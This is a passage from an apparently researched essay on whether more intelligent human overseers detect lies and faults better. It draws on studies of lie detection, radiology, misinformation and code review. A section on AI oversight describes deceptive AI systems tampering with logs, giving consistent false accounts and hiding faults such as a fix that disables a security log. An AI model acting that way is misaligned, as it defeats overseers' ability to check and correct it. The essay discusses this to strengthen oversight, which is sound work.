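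Education is a rough proxy for general cognitive ability, so this result is some evidence that ability doesn't help much. The result for experience is less surprising, since a police officer who believes a liar often never finds out. The design of the experiments may also partly explain Aamodt and Custer's result. Outside the laboratory, people often catch a lie because the story makes no sense or conflicts with what someone else has said, and the recordings in most of these studies offered few chances to notice that.

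Wright and colleagues measured intelligence directly. They put 51 adults into small groups to play a game for two £50 prizes, one for the most credible speaker and one for the most accurate judge. On each turn, one player got a card with instructions to give either their real opinion or a false one on a topic, such as whether to ban smoking in public places. The player spoke for about 20 seconds, and the others wrote down whether they thought the player was lying.

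The players were right 54.1% of the time, almost exactly the usual average, but they recognized a higher share of lies (57.1%) than of truths (51.1%). The competition probably made them more suspicious. Their average d′ was 0.24, so being readier to call a statement a lie did not make them much better at telling lies from truths.

Good liars also tended to be good lie-catchers. Players' d′ as judges correlated at −0.35 with how easily others could tell those players' lies from their truths. This suggests that people differ somewhat in real lie-catching ability, since scores that reflected only luck should not correlate with anything. Wright and colleagues tentatively attribute the correlation to practice or to closer attention to other people.

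IQ did not seem to be part of this ability. Only 31 of the players took the IQ test, and no correlation between IQ and performance, as a judge or as a liar, was larger than 0.18. This is weak evidence, because with 31 people an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5.

Law and colleagues gave more tests to more people. In their first study, 126 psychology students in Sydney judged 12 recordings of people speaking German. The researchers thought differences between judges might show up more clearly if the words couldn't influence them. They excluded from the analysis the three students who understood German. The students also took tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, verbal analogies, fluid intelligence, hearing and emotion recognition.

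The students were right only 45.4% of the time, significantly less often than if they had guessed. None of the mental tests had a significant correlation with accuracy after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Before the correction, one test of emotion recognition did, but students who read faces better were slightly less accurate.

This study can't rule out a real link between intelligence and lie detection, because its lie-detection scores were so noisy. Their consistency was 0.15, and that of the fluid intelligence test was 0.69. If fluid intelligence had a true correlation of 0.40 with the ability to detect lies, the expected correlation between the two scores would be

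0.40 × √(0.15 × 0.69) = 0.13

A study would need around 470 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Law and colleagues had also removed the material an intelligent judge could reason about. A student who doesn't understand German can't notice that a story is implausible or contradicts itself.

In their second study, the judges could understand the language, as 117 German adults judged German speakers. Accuracy rose to 55.7%, but the consistency of the judges' scores was only 0.03. The speakers, by contrast, differed greatly in how accurately they were judged. Judges were right about one speaker only 18% of the time and about another 90%. Only 46 of these judges had completed other tests, too few for a useful analysis of intelligence.

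Understanding a speaker's words may not always help people detect lies. Law and colleagues cite a study in which people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows brain damage, detected lies better than healthy people, who did no better than chance. A fluent lie can apparently distract listeners from any clues in the speaker's face and voice.

Some narrower abilities may matter. In *Deception Detection and Truth Detection Are Dependent on Different Cognitive and Emotional Traits*, Stewart, Atherton and Wright Whelan (2018) showed 115 people video clips of liars and truth-tellers in real, high-stakes situations. People who were better at recognizing emotions and working out what others think or know were better at recognizing lies. Those whose attention responded faster to alerts were better at recognizing truths.

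Stewart and colleagues conclude that detecting lies and detecting truths are separate skills. Alternatively, people with some of these traits may have a different threshold for calling a statement a lie. Comparing d′ would help separate the two explanations. Working out what others think is also partly a reasoning skill, so these results don't rule out that general ability helps when the stakes are high and judges understand what they hear.

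### Why ability adds so little

Popular advice on lie detection assumes that people look for the wrong signs. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, but liars do not look away more than truth-tellers. If people relied on this belief when judging, a smarter or better-informed judge could do much better by ignoring it.

Hartwig and Bond found that people don't rely much on eye contact when judging whether someone is lying. Across many experiments, eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with being judged a liar. The correlations were much stronger for seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Judges also distrusted statements with few details, which is a valid but weak cue. The number of details correlated at −0.20 with lying but −0.37 with being judged a liar.

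An earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues in 120 studies and found that most had little or no relation to lying. Liars' voices are slightly higher and their pupils more dilated. They talk for less time, and their stories are a little less plausible and less logically structured. Fidgeting and blushing are not reliable signs. For the 57 cues that Hartwig and Bond could compare, the average strength of the correlation was 0.09 with actual lying and 0.25 with people's judgements of lying.

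Using the lens model, Hartwig and Bond then divided people's accuracy into three parts:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

People's judgements of whether someone is lying have a correlation of 0.21 with the truth. The cues predict lying with a correlation of 0.36, compared with an average of about 0.80 in the wider range of tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed. People's consistency in using the cues is 0.63, and the match between their weighting of the cues and the best weighting is 0.93.

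Learning better weights would therefore improve accuracy by almost nothing, since perfect weights would raise the 0.21 only to about 0.23. Perfect consistency as well would raise it to 0.36, which is still far below what ordinary people achieve in many other tasks. Intelligence might improve consistency, but Hartwig and Bond analysed average judges and did not compare bright ones with others. The 0.93 is approximate because they calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies. The ceiling of 0.36 applies to the behaviour that researchers measured in these experiments, mostly in statements from strangers, and a judge who can check the facts has better cues.

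Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, suggests another explanation for the average of 54%, which is that most liars are almost impossible to detect from their behaviour, while a few give themselves away. If judges were always right about 8% of statements and had to guess about the other 92%, they would be right 54% of the time. A brilliant judge would then have no advantage, because everyone would catch the transparent liars and could only guess about the rest. The wide differences between senders in Law and colleagues' second study partly support Levine's explanation. But judges were right about one sender only 18% of the time, so some senders are misleading, not just hard to read.

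Levine's wider account, truth-default theory, holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. They become suspicious only when prompted, for example by an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. This usually serves people well because most statements are honest. A judge who recognizes 47% of lies and 61% of truths is right 54% of the time when half of the statements are lies, but almost 60% of the time when only a tenth are.

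The theory also points to a gap in the evidence on ability. In the standard experiment, researchers tell the judges that some statements are lies, so the judges are already suspicious. Outside the laboratory, people must first think to question a statement. A more intelligent or knowledgeable person might notice sooner that a claim doesn't fit with other facts, but the standard experiment can't measure that advantage.

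### What raises accuracy

In a pooled analysis of 30 controlled studies, training people to detect lies improved their overall accuracy slightly, by 0.33 standard deviations. On a test of 20 statements, that would raise the average score from 54% to about 58%. Recognition of lies improved by 0.42 standard deviations, while recognition of truths hardly changed (0.06). If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have misjudged more truths, so it seems to have slightly improved their ability to tell lies from truths. Courses about what people say helped more than courses about their body language.

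This difference makes sense if a speaker's words carry more information than their behaviour. Law and colleagues cite research in which content-based methods raised accuracy to 71%. Those methods require more of the judge than watching a recording does, so comparing that figure with the usual 54% isn't fair, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the standard task.

Interviewers can also make lies easier to detect by asking questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. A liar who has prepared a story about dinner with a friend will have answers ready about the food and the conversation, but may not have any about where the friend sat or how they split the bill. If two people claim to have been at the same dinner, the interviewer can ask them these questions separately and compare their answers. Honest people forget details too, so the questions need to be about things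 someone who was there would probably remember.

The largest improvements come from evidence. In a technique called the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer who already knows something about the event withholds it at first. Suppose someone stole a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the police found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If the police mention the fingerprints immediately, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for touching the briefcase. If they first ask the suspect to describe the visit to the shop, and then ask whether the suspect touched anything, a guilty suspect has a reason to leave the briefcase out, while an innocent one who moved it does not. The police then compare the suspect's account with the fingerprints.

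Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) tested this with 82 police trainees, who interviewed people playing suspects in a staged theft. Trainees who had learned the technique judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for those who had not. They did better because liars contradicted the evidence more often when they didn't know what the interviewer had, not because their suspects were less skilful liars to begin with. With about 41 interviews in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is far larger than any plausible effect of choosing brighter judges for the standard task. If judges' true ability has a spread of 3 to 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.40 with IQ, 15 extra IQ points would add only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy.

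Everyday experience also suggests that evidence matters most. When Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a lie, most described information from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. Many had found out well after the lie was told.

The technique needs evidence that the liar doesn't know about, and it works less well if the liar guesses what the interviewer has. It's also unclear whether intelligent interviewers use it better. They might, because the interviewer has to work out what a guilty person would want to hide and choose questions that don't reveal the evidence.

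### From human liars to AI text

An overseer who reads an AI system's output cannot study a face or voice, but this probably matters little because those cues are weak even in people. Bond and DePaulo found that judges detect lies better when they can hear them than when they can only see them, which suggests that speech carries more of the useful information. However, the verbal cues may not apply to AI. Human liars tend to give fewer details than people telling the truth, whereas a language model can produce as many plausible details for a false account as for a true one.

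The experiments give little reason to expect smarter overseers to do much better if they only read what a system has written and judge whether it seems honest. But overseers can do more than read, and some methods that work with human liars should be easier to use with AI. For example, an overseer could ask a coding agent which files it changed and which tests it ran, then compare its answers with a log. The answers are more useful if the agent has no information about the log's contents.

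Overseers can also question a model in ways they couldn't question a person. They can return to the same point in a conversation and ask a different question each time, without the model remembering the earlier attempts. They can give the same records to several fresh copies of the model and compare their explanations. A human suspect will try to keep a second account consistent with the first, but a copy that can't see the first account has to produce its own. Comparing explanations won't expose a lie if every copy tells the same one.

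A contradiction between an AI's account and the records would also be weaker evidence of deception than it is with a person. An innocent person usually remembers roughly what they did an hour ago, so a serious conflict is suspicious, but language models sometimes make up explanations for their own actions without any apparent aim of misleading anyone. The contradiction still shows that something is wrong with the account, which may be enough to reject it. The comparison also depends on accurate records. A deceptive system may tamper with them, as in AISI's July 2026 incident, so overseers need logs that it can't change.

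A judge in an experiment meets a dozen or more people, some of whom are easy to read, while an overseer may spend months with the output of a single model. If that model is very credible, it could mislead most of its overseers in the same cases, so a second reader would add less protection than one might hope. But overseers who get feedback can learn the model's habits, while judges in the standard experiment hear only strangers and usually don't find out whether they were right.

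Intelligence may help more with questioning and checking than with judging recordings, because overseers have to reason to think of a revealing question and to notice when an answer doesn't fit the log. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Law and colleagues let their judges question a sender or look anything up, so we can't infer from their results how much intelligence would help an overseer who can do both.

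## Correlational studies of intelligence and expertise

Researchers have also compared people's mental test scores with how well they do their jobs, play chess, read X-rays and recognize false news. Most of these tasks give people more to reason about than a recording of a stranger does.

### Job performance

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review of hiring methods put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. Most of the studies behind such figures compare employees' scores on a mental test with their supervisors' ratings of them. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this evidence and lowered the estimate to about 0.31. Ability would then account for roughly 10% of the variation in performance rather than 26%.

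Both figures are correlations that researchers have adjusted upwards, because supervisors' ratings are noisy and employers tend not to hire the applicants with the lowest scores. The dispute is about how much to adjust for the missing low scorers, a problem called range restriction. A large correction makes sense if the employer hired people by their test scores. But many studies test existing employees, whom the employer may have hired for other reasons, so their scores may vary almost as much as the applicants' did. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews routinely overcorrected such studies.

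A correlation of 0.31 among employees implies one of 0.44 among applicants if the employees' scores are two-thirds as spread out as the applicants', but stays at 0.31 if the spread is the same. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the larger corrections for this difference in spread and rejects the claim that ability predicts performance much less well than psychologists had thought. Another objection is that the revision ignores job complexity, since ability may matter more in complex work.

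Both estimates are positive, but they relate general ability to overall job performance, and few jobs consist mainly of finding faults. Supervisors' ratings also reflect speed, reliability and getting on with colleagues, so an overseer who promptly approved everything might still be rated well.

### Chess and the effect of skill

Chess offers a more objective measure of performance, because players earn numerical ratings from their results. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. The correlations were similar across abilities, at 0.24 for fluid reasoning and for processing speed, 0.25 for short-term memory and 0.22 for acquired knowledge.

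The correlation with fluid reasoning was weaker among better and older players. It was 0.32 in samples of unranked players and 0.14 in ranked ones, and it was 0.32 among young people and 0.11 among adults.

Range restriction could explain part of the fall from 0.32 to 0.14. It could explain the whole fall only if either fluid reasoning or chess skill varied just 42% as much among ranked players as among unranked ones. For intelligence, that would be about as narrow as the spread within the top tenth of the general population. Ranked players are probably not that alike in intelligence, so the fall may not be entirely a statistical artefact.

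The rest of the decline fits the idea that knowledge can replace capacity, since experienced players recognize most threats on sight. Less able players who earn a ranking have probably also trained harder than more able ones, which would mask some of the effect of intelligence. By analogy, general ability may matter most for overseers who are new to the work.

### Finding abnormalities in images

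Looking for disease in medical images is closer to an overseer's work. In *Both fluid intelligence and visual object recognition ability relate to nodule detection*, Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier (2018) tested how well radiologists and other people could find lung nodules (small abnormal spots) in chest X-rays. They also measured fluid intelligence and object recognition ability, the ability to see fine differences between similar things, such as two kinds of bird.

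Experience in radiology accounted for about 50% of the variation in scores. Fluid intelligence and object recognition together accounted for another 15%, or 30% of the variation that experience did not explain. So among people with the same experience, the more able ones were better at finding nodules.

Experience probably looks so important partly because the sample included people with none. Within a hospital department, where everyone has trained for years, experience would vary less and ability might explain a larger share of the differences. It's also unclear how much of the 15% reflects fluid intelligence and how much reflects object recognition, a more specialized visual skill.

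Other kinds of visual search also seem to depend on specialized skills. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, visual processing, which includes the ability to mentally rotate a shape and separate it from its background, predicted how well people inspected X-ray images of baggage. Wagner, Zurlo and Rusconi (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Individual differences in visual search* and found that visual processing was more consistently linked to performance than the other abilities they examined, including fluid reasoning and working memory. Conscientiousness, a personality trait, was also consistently linked to performance. In one study they describe, trained searchers who were more conscientious missed fewer targets, perhaps because they kept up their effort longer.

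### Missing the unexpected

Knowing what to look for can matter more than any of these traits. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes a study in which brain specialists read MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. In routine readings, they missed the lesions in 21 patients, a hit rate of 65%. Two radiologists who were told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, or about 93%. The instruction may have made the radiologists more willing to report a lesion as well as directing their attention, and the study can't separate these effects because all 60 patients had lesions.

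People concentrating on one thing often miss something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Trafton Drew and colleagues demonstrated it in 2013 with 24 radiologists, who searched five sets of lung scans for nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training missed it too, but they were also much worse at finding nodules.

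Radiologists miss real disease in the same way. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass. Two-thirds failed to report the mass. Neither their years of experience nor the number of chest scans they read each week predicted who reported it.

Attention works partly by filtering. In laboratory experiments, people tracking black shapes among white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, while people tracking white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. A radiologist searching for pale spots may therefore be more likely to overlook a dark abnormality.

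Expertise can make people ignore more of what seems irrelevant to their task. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the prints in a fingerprint-matching task. Professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of skill, because the analysts had learned to ignore whatever doesn't help to match prints. But experience can also help people notice something unexpected that is relevant to their work. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the car's dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers.

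General ability seems to make little difference to whether people notice something unexpected. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples from 38 articles, in which none of the usual measures, including fluid intelligence and working memory, strongly predicted who would notice. The same measures do predict how well people divide their attention between things they expect.

These null results rest on a very noisy measure. Each participant usually provides only one yes-or-no result, because people who have met one surprise start looking for others. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* reports that noticing in one such task correlated only minimally with noticing in another. If that correlation were 0.05, even a perfect predictor could correlate at only about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05) with the result of one task. These experiments could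 therefore miss a small advantage that could still add up over thousands of reviews. Frischkorn (2024), in *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities*, attributes the inconsistent evidence largely to small samples and differing methods, and describes plans for a larger study.

How an organization arranges the work has clearer effects. When surgeons watched a video of an operation, 47% of those with no other task noticed a stray swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 8% of those who had to count the movements of two instruments. Hults and colleagues suggest having a second person review the same material with a different goal. A laboratory could ask one overseer to check whether an agent's code fixes a bug and another to check what else the code changes. The first overseer might not notice that the fix also turns off a security log, even if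 they are an excellent programmer.

### Recognizing AI-generated faces

General ability may also not help when people know exactly what they are looking for. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, showed 250 adults 60 pairs of faces for 1.5 seconds each. Each pair contained one photograph and one AI-generated face, and participants had to choose the real one. This design prevents people from scoring better just by calling more faces fake.

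Participants were right about 65% of the time. Their accuracy correlated 0.20 with object recognition ability but only 0.08 with general ability, which Chow and colleagues measured with tests of vocabulary, grammatical reasoning and mental paper folding. The 95% interval for general ability ran from −0.05 to 0.20, so a strong link between general ability and accuracy is unlikely. This result is better evidence than the null results from lie detection, because scores on the face test were much more consistent (about 0.80, compared with 0.15 in Law and colleagues' first study).

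The faces contained useful cues. ChatGPT-4o chose correctly in 56 of the 60 pairs, although its training data may have included some of these public images. People who could look as long as they liked were right 73% of the time. So part of the difficulty was seeing the cues, and people who were better at seeing them were not much better at reasoning.

Chow and colleagues used faces from an older generator because newer ones would leave almost everyone guessing. When fakes are that hard to detect, even exceptional visual skill may add little. Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* describes a test of 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, and 89 other people. The researchers had removed images with obvious flaws. Ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance, and the super-recognisers did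 slightly better than they did.

### Telling true news from false

Some of the strongest evidence that better thinkers are harder to mislead comes from studies of news headlines. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. Participants were right 68% of the time on average.

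Most of these studies measured analytical thinking with the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Sultan and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure how well people distinguished true from false headlines (discrimination) separately from their general tendency to call headlines true. Average discrimination was 1.19, and the table shows how both measures varied with other factors.

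| Factor | Change in discrimination | Change in tendency to call headlines true |
|---|---|---|
| More analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Greater age | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More education | +0.07 (not clearly different from zero) | +0.10 |
| Headline that suits the reader's politics | +0.10 (not clearly different from zero) | +0.29 |

Analytical thinkers were somewhat more suspicious, but they were also much better at telling true headlines from false ones.

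Because the model included education and analytical thinking together, the small figure for education estimates only what extra schooling adds among people who do equally well on the puzzles. If schooling improves reasoning, or good reasoners stay in school longer, that benefit would appear under analytical thinking instead. Still, a degree by itself seems to be a poor sign that someone will recognize false news.

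It's less clear whether intelligence explains the result. A person can fail the bat-and-ball puzzle because the arithmetic is too hard, or because they don't stop to check their first answer. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't know exactly what the test measures. It probably measures both general ability and a habit of careful thought, so selecting overseers for IQ alone might bring only part of the benefit.

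Better cues also helped, with discrimination 0.44 higher when the headline appeared with its source. However, as in the standard lie-detection experiment, readers knew they were judging truth, and in almost all the studies half the headlines were false.

Existing beliefs can matter too. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) reports that belief in pseudoscience was the most important influence, though a modest one, on how well people told true health claims from false ones. Intelligent people can still hold false beliefs, and an overseer with a mistaken theory of how a model works might similarly misjudge its outputs.

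### Favouring one's own side

People who reason well in general may still judge evidence by whether it suits them. In 2007, Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked more than 1,400 university students to evaluate factual claims that might be unwelcome to some of them. Smokers, for example, were less willing to accept a claim about the harm of second-hand smoke. Students with higher cognitive ability showed almost as much of this bias as the others.

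Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their political side, a tendency they called motivated numeracy. They gave about 1,100 American adults a table of invented results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, numerate people interpreted it better than less numerate people did. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, numerate people did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, Democrats and Republicans with good number skills disagreed more than those with poor skills.

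Later results are mixed. Sultan and colleagues note that studies with large, representative samples failed to reproduce the effect. In their own data, people were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this tendency was stronger among analytical thinkers (by 0.16), though they advise caution because the difference is small. Analytical thinkers were still better overall at telling true headlines from false ones.

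Overseers can also have non-political reasons to favor one conclusion. An overseer who helped build a model, or whose bonus depends on its release, has a reason to accept an innocent explanation for a worrying result. The research on motivated numeracy doesn't establish that a smarter person would do worse in this position, but Stanovich and West's result suggests that they might not do much better. Giving the review to someone with no stake in the release addresses the problem more directly than choosing a smarter reviewer.

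### Accepting corrections

Overseers also need to change their minds when new evidence shows that they trusted a system too much. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* describes two experiments on this, with 355 and 725 participants. Some participants read an invented news story about an Estonian company that lost money because it let its staff choose their own working hours. They later read a correction saying that the losses had a different cause.

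In two experiments, people who scored higher on a test of logical reasoning changed their attitudes more after a correction. The standardized effects were 0.15 and 0.17, so reasoning ability accounted for only 2% or 3% of the variation in how much people changed. Reasoning ability predicted the change better than need for cognition, a self-reported measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which had no significant overall effect in either experiment.

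The evidence has limits. Reasoning scores did not predict how far the misled group's final attitudes differed from those of people who had never read the false story. Few participants had strong opinions on the topic, so the experiments don't show what happens when a correction is unwelcome. Participants also only had to accept a correction, which is easier than finding the error themselves.

### Where ability seems to help

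More able people tend to do better at finding lung nodules and recognizing false headlines. In both tasks, people know what they are looking for, and the material contains cues they can learn or reason about. The kind of ability matters, since visual skill helps people recognize AI-generated faces but general intelligence apparently does not. No measure of general ability has dependably predicted who will notice unexpected objects or detect lies in recorded statements.

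The cues to errors in code and research are usually in the content, so noticing them takes reasoning. It is therefore plausible that people with higher general ability catch more of the faults they are looking for. This is much less likely for faults they aren't looking for, including any that a deceptive system has placed outside their search. Even for expected faults, the link is uncertain, because the nodule study combined fluid intelligence with visual skill, and the headline studies used puzzles that reward both intelligence and the habit of checking.

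## Experiments with planted defects in software

Code review tests more directly whether ability helps people find faults. Researchers plant defects in a program, ask developers to review it, and count how many each developer finds. Most of these experiments record only the developers' experience and habits, but in one the researchers also tested working memory.

### Working memory and scattered defects

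In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked developers to review three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, finished all three reviews. They saw 31 lines of code in the first change, and 233 and 490 in the other two. The three changes contained 22 defects, of which the researchers had planted 19.

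Six of the defects were delocalized (hard to see without combining several parts of the code), and the other 16 were localized. This invented program has one defect of each kind:

```python
# accounts.py
def transfer(source, target, amount):
    if amount < 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    source.balance -= amount
    target.balance += amount

# refunds.py
def refund(shop, customer, amount):
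    transfer(customer, shop, amount)
```

The localized defect is in the test `amount < 0`, which lets zero through even though the error message requires a positive amount. The delocalized defect is in `refund`, which should move money from the shop to the customer. But `transfer` takes money from the first account listed, so this refund charges the customer. The last line looks reasonable by itself, so to see the mistake, a reviewer has to remember or look up the order that `transfer` expects, perhaps after reading hundreds of other lines. A programmer who already knows `transfer` well would need less working memory for this.

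Forty-five of the developers took a working memory test in which they had to remember letters while solving arithmetic problems. Baum and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which depend on how often the developer with the better memory score in each pair also found more defects.

| Defects | Rank correlation between working memory and number found |
|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.05 |
| 6 delocalized | 0.24 |
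| 16 localized | −0.01 |

A rank correlation of 0.24 means that, ignoring ties, in slightly over 60% of pairs of developers, the one with the better memory found more delocalized defects. It corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37 if both scores are normally distributed.

With 45 people, each of these correlations has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so the true correlation could be close to zero for delocalized defects, or modestly positive for localized ones. The result for delocalized defects was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had chosen, but would have narrowly missed the same threshold in a two-sided test.

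Baum and colleagues told the developers to report anything they suspected and counted only the real defects they found, so the study gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. But a lower threshold for reporting probably doesn't explain the result, because it should have helped people find localized defects too.

Baum and colleagues suggest that a good working memory is necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects. Developers with low working memory scores generally found few of these defects, while some with high scores found many and others found few. The evidence that a good memory is necessary is weak, because only a few developers had low scores. Half scored 45 or more out of 50.

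Other factors mattered at least as much. The number of delocalized defects developers found had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time they spent reviewing, 0.31 with how often they reviewed code in their normal work and 0.24 with their years of professional experience. Review time was also the best predictor of how many defects they found overall.

The experiment has several weaknesses:

- Thirty-seven developers dropped out during the two larger reviews. On average they had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change, so the people who remained probably differed less in skill than developers in general.
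- Many scores were close to the maximum, so the memory test could hardly distinguish between the best performers.
- Six delocalized defects are too few to measure anyone's skill precisely.

The first two problems would tend to hide a real effect of working memory. The third adds noise and makes it risky to generalize to other delocalized defects.

A single session may also miss some of the benefit of working memory. Baum and colleagues cite a study of professional programmers in which working memory affected programming performance through programming knowledge. If people with better working memory learn more from the same years of work, some of the benefit will show up as expertise.

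### The size of the change

Baum and colleagues planted the same type of defect, two arguments in the wrong order, in both the small change and the 490-line one. In the small change, 76% of the developers found it. Among those who reviewed the 490-line change as their first large one, 36% found one of the two defects of this type.

The researchers had expected large changes to overload people's working memory. If so, developers with low memory scores should have done especially badly on them, but there was no significant sign of this. Developers may have read the large changes less carefully. By the second large review, the average time had fallen from 30 minutes to 21, and the number of defects found from 3.7 to 3.0. The small change always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the difference between small and large changes, although the gap was about as wide in the first large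 review as in the second.

The researchers also tested whether showing related parts of the code next to each other helps. In one comparison, developers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one. The gap was wider among those with below-average memory scores, but neither difference was statistically significant, and another comparison gave mixed results.

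### Faults in written requirements

Reviewers can also look for faults in a program's requirements, which describe what it should do, before anyone writes the code. Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, gave 38 master's students requirements documents for two video games. These contained 183 faults, such as ambiguous wording or missing information about inputs. The students inspected one document as plain text and the other with a diagram of how the parts of the system interact.

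Broccia and colleagues' scoring penalized students for false reports as well as missed faults. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.47 with text alone and 0.46 with a diagram. The researchers had also tested the students' working memory and ability to mentally rotate objects, but neither had a significant effect of its own on the scores.

This doesn't show that working memory is irrelevant. The statistical model also included combinations of the two abilities, so its separate test for working memory applies to someone with a mental rotation score of zero. The lowest score among these students was 0.775 out of 1, so the test doesn't describe any of them.

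Broccia and colleagues put more weight on a combined effect, in which students strong in both abilities did worse at finding faults when they had a diagram. They suggest that these students may have tried to process too much at once. But the p-value was 0.077, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but above the usual 0.05. Most students also had nearly perfect rotation scores, so the result depends on a few people. Broccia and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with software diagrams in which the same two abilities were only weakly and inconsistently correlated with finding defects.

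### Telling reviewers what to look for

Some reviewers miss a defect because they are looking for something else. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a program that let employees buy extra vacation days. The researchers did not mention security at first.

The program had one of two security flaws. In one version, an attacker could type database commands into the field for an employee's ID, and the program would run them. This is called SQL injection, and many programmers know it from textbooks. In the other version, the program accepted negative numbers, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money. Both flaws existed because the program didn't check what users entered.

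After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning by those who had missed it | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Negative numbers | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of 52 (13%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |

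The warning seems to have helped, but some people might have found the flaw on a second reading anyway. The evidence for a difference between the two flaws is stronger because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Many participants recognized a famous example of the problem, but far fewer noticed a less familiar one. People can spot the second flaw without special knowledge of security if they think to enter a negative number. General ability might help people think of such a case, but Braz and colleagues did not measure that ability.

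Participants who often reviewed code, or who usually thought about security when they wrote it, were more likely to find the flaws at first. Years of professional experience made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. The program also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 participants found, and finding it did not significantly predict finding the security flaw. If a general talent for review explained most of the differences between people, those who found the bug should have been more likely to find the security flaw, but one defect of each kind is a very noisy measure of talent.

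In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions more rigorously. They randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups, all of which reviewed the same code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

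| Instructions | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

In a study by Braz and colleagues, the odds of finding a vulnerability (the number of participants who found it divided by the number who missed it) were eight times higher with security instructions. They describe participants with these instructions as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but for the password flaw, the probability roughly tripled.

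The checklists made no significant difference, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws. A modest benefit is still possible. For the password flaw, the 7-percentage-point gap between the tailored checklist and the simple instruction has a 95% interval from about −13 to 28 points.

Some participants' comments suggest why a checklist might not help. One noticed that the program used MD5 but thought it was a good choice. A checklist item about weak methods of protecting passwords can't help a reviewer who doesn't know which methods are weak. Other participants went back and found a flaw because of an item, so a checklist can remind people to look for flaws they already know how to recognize.

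These results are hit rates, so they don't show whether the instructions also led people to report more problems that weren't real, which is a serious possibility. Braz and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

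Some of those developers may have reported problems more readily, while others may have found more of everything because they looked for longer. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

### Experience in real reviews

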